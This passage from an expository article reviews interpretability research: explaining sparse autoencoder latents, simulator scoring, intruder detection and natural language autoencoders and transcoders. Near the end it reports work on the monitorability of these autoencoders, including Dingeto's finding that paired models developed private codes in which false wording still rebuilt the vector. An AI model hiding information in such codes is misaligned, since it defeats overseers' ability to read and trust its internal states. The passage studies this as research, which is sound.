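Paulo and Belrose concluded that existing explanations are too vague about when a latent is inactive. A likely reason is that EleutherAI's pipeline showed the explainer only excerpts in which the latent was active, so the explainer's only examples of inactivity were the unmarked tokens in those excerpts.

Paulo and Belrose suggested giving the explainer excerpts for pairs of very similar latents, so that it can write the difference into each explanation. For example, one latent might be active on "search" when someone is looking for a missing person, and another on "search" in book titles. They thought this contrast might also raise sensitivity, which quantile normalization had lowered.

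The evidence suggests that Llama did not mainly confuse similar latents, which is the error contrast pairs would help most to fix. Most random text has nothing to do with any given latent, so few of Llama's many false positives can have been near misses. In the Gemma tests, the latents that Llama wrongly picked also showed no sign of resembling the active ones. Contrast pairs could therefore sharpen explanations without removing most of the false positives.

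### Harder counterexamples

Later researchers have worked on more specific explanations. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also describe existing explanations as too broad. They test each explanation on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent, and report that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also replace the single description with a structured format made of several components, which suits latents that respond to more than one kind of context, and use a tree-based procedure to revise the explanation repeatedly. The structured format and the revision procedure both improved the explanations.

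*SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a similar test with people. Annotators read an explanation and chose which of two texts fit it. One text strongly activated the latent, and the other had a similar meaning but did not activate it. Annotators chose correctly more often with explanations from the new method. Explanations can evidently be made more specific than those in the Pythia experiment, but choosing between two texts is much easier than finding 32 active latents among 32,768.

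### Was the simulator too weak?

Llama may not have made full use of the explanations. In the Gemma tests, a simulator with 70 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 8 billion, which suggests that size alone was not the problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a larger difference between two simulators that used the same explanations.

Chen took 49 latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small and cut 64-token windows from web text, about half of them around places where the latent was active. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions had an average correlation of 0.194 with the true activations. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, reached 0.331. When Chen shuffled the explanations among latents, the correlations fell to 0.019 and 0.013, so both models' predictions depended on the explanations.

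Llama rated all the tokens at once and Jev answered a separate question about each, so the comparison is between methods as well as models. Still, it suggests that a better simulator would have reduced the damage to Pythia, though probably not by enough. A correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation, and Chen's latents were active in about half of the windows, far more often than in ordinary text.

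Calibration noise may also have contributed, but the variant that beat zero ablation does not show how much, because it used part of the answer. Noise is unlikely to be the whole problem, since normalization cannot correct a poor ranking. Chen's low correlations also point to poor predictions, not just wrongly scaled ones, because multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the correlation.

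### Simulators that ignore explanations

A simulator may also do its task without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this with text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). A language model had to predict which label a classifier would give to a new text, with or without an explanation of how the classifier worked. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the text's correct label would score 0.5.

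Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation. Adding explanations usually raised the scores only a little, and the content of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the dentist class to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method gave a concept that counted against the class, with the words "scholarship" and "professor". Both explanations led to a score of 0.712.

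With the class names hidden, the best-scoring "explanation" just named the predicted class. This gave the simulator the meaning of the anonymous labels but no information about how the classifier worked.

Llama could not have taken the same shortcut in the Pythia experiment, because the explanation was its only information about which latent to rate. It could still have given high ratings to certain kinds of words regardless of the explanation. A run with shuffled explanations, like Chen's, would have shown whether it did, but Paulo and Belrose did not report one.

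Chen found a related problem in the data for fuzzing tests. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, 91.3% of the stored activating excerpts had the strongest activation on the middle token. Chen had to reconstruct from the pipeline's code which tokens the tests had marked. A rule that accepted an excerpt whenever its middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had graded the explanations. A rule that only counted the marks did almost as well as the middle-token rule. Chen found no sign that the language models relied on the middle mark, though they may have used the number of marks. Detection tests do not mark tokens, so this flaw does not affect the scores that Paulo and Belrose used to choose latents for their partial rewrites.

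### Latents without a short description

Even a perfect explainer would fail if a latent had no meaning that fits in a sentence. In a later paper, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) question the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that people can state briefly. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, with or without an explanation.

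Paulo and Belrose tested this with intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five short excerpts, four of which activate the same latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M, and found the intruder 64% of the time. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time for only one in seven.

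If Pythia's latents are similar, most of them follow a pattern that people can see. The partial rewrites also suggest that latents without a pattern were not the main problem. Few such latents should be among those with the highest detection scores, yet replacing only the top 20% was hardly better than setting them to zero.

However, intruder detection is a lenient test. The intruder comes from text that activates other latents, so it usually has little in common with the other four excerpts. If all four contain the word "search", a person can find the intruder without knowing that the latent is inactive on "search" in a book title. Paulo and Belrose's results therefore do not show that people could state exactly when a latent is active, which a rewrite requires.

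The strength of an activation was especially hard to recognize. In another version of the test, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength from the other four. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak activation from four of the strongest in 51% of trials, but it did no better than chance when the other four were weak.

The study also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the simulator in the Pythia experiment, identified the intruder only 27% of the time. A model of this size seems to have trouble recognizing a latent's pattern even from examples. Detection scores correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing scores, so choosing latents by fuzzing score might have led to better partial rewrites.

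The evidence does not show whether the explanations fall short because they are limited to one sentence or because no description of any length could specify exactly when some latents activate. One way to test the limit would be to give the simulator a set of activating and non-activating excerpts instead of a sentence. If it predicted activations much better, that would show that the sentence leaves out information the excerpts contain. Paulo and Belrose did not try this in the rewriting experiment.

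### Reception of the experiment

The experiment has drawn little published discussion, and there is no known replication or extended critique. Paulo and Belrose had planned a new draft with better estimates of the quantiles, but no revised version is known. The main discussion is in their own later paper, where they describe the results as "mostly negative". They compare the idea to concept bottleneck models, which make predictions using concepts that people can name. Those models learn the concepts during training, whereas the rewriting experiment tried to find them in a model that had already been trained.

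### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes a different way to pass a model's internal activity through text. They trained two language models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives a whole vector from the residual stream, which they call an activation, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the vector.

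Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer the vector comes from. The verbalizer receives the vector in place of a word in its prompt. Because untrained copies write nonsense about such vectors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the pair on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the original texts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its style at the end of the first stage.

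They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always returning the average vector would score 0. For three Claude models, the pairs reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

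These figures are not comparable with the losses in the Pythia experiment, and the task is also different. Llama had one fixed sentence for each latent and had to work out from a new text whether the latent should be active. The verbalizer sees the vector itself and writes a new description for each one, so the model under study must compute the vector first. A natural language autoencoder can translate the result of a computation into text, but it cannot replace the computation, whereas a successful rewrite of Pythia's feedforward network would have.

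Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description changes the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words with ones that fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's residual stream. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

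The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's general theme, and that claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

### Good reconstruction with false descriptions

The main objection to the method is that a description can lead to a good reconstruction without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require readable or accurate text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only shows that a description contains enough information to identify a vector. A false sentence could identify it just as well if the reconstructor has learned which vector goes with that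 sentence. They consider the rhyme test stronger evidence because it checks the effect on the model's output, but they argue that such tests show only that a state influences a choice, not that the state is the plan or belief the description names.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested identification and accuracy separately, using a published autoencoder. The reconstructor turned descriptions into vectors, and Denamganaï checked which was closer to the real one. The correct description's vector was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was a copy with one claim made false, the correct description's vector was closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is barely distinguishable from guessing. However, the verbalizer wrote the "correct" descriptions,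 so some may have been wrong before any claim was changed.

Denamganaï points out that training never requires a description to rule anything out. The explanations in the Pythia experiment had the same weakness.

Dingeto (2026) ran a larger audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably for only about 2% of them. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends more on the general topic than on the details.

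Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was fully known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor rebuild the vector. Much of this wording stopped helping when Dingeto switched to a separately trained reconstructor.

Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its internal vectors. In Pythia 160M, this made 64 chosen words much easier to detect while increasing loss by about 0.01 nats. But a newly trained verbalizer still stated the chosen content correctly less than half of the time. The method also changes the model, whereas the rewriting experiment aimed to explain a finished model as it is.

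The closest thing to a reply is Bazzani and Mossing's November 2026 paper, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original autoencoders. They agree that a verbalizer could satisfy the training objective in unhelpful ways, such as repeating the original text word for word. They added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

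They also found evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own internal vectors than when given the text itself.

But better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used to solve math problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details that help reconstruction little with details that help it more.

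### Natural language transcoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a vector at one point in a model. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (Hao, 2026) proposed natural language transcoders to describe what happens between two points. The verbalizer describes the difference between the residual stream before and after a stack of layers, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild this difference from the description.

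In the first test, the stack was all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Hao started with explanations from another language model, which saw the text and the tokens that the layers had made more or less likely. The verbalizer and reconstructor then trained together, as in Anthropic's method. On 5,000 new examples, Hao measured how well the reconstructed difference preserved Qwen's predictions:

| | After initial training | After reinforcement learning |
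|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence from Qwen's predictions | 5.57 | 2.22 |
| Same most likely next token as Qwen | 11.9% | 29.5% |

This is closer to the Pythia test than reconstruction error alone, because it measures how much the text damages next-token predictions. The damage was large, and the top prediction changed in about 70% of cases.

Hao also checked 100 explanations by hand. The predicted continuation was plausible in 48 of them, and the claims about which tokens the layers had promoted or suppressed were correct in 48. Only 20 passed both checks, slightly fewer than the 23 expected if the two were unrelated, so explanations with plausible continuations were no more likely to be right about the tokens.

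Hao's verbalizer receives only the change that the layers have already made, so the method, despite its name, does not compute an output from an input as an ordinary transcoder does. Hao notes that different contexts can produce similar changes, so the verbalizer may detect that a number comes next but not which one. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a model of 7 billion parameters.
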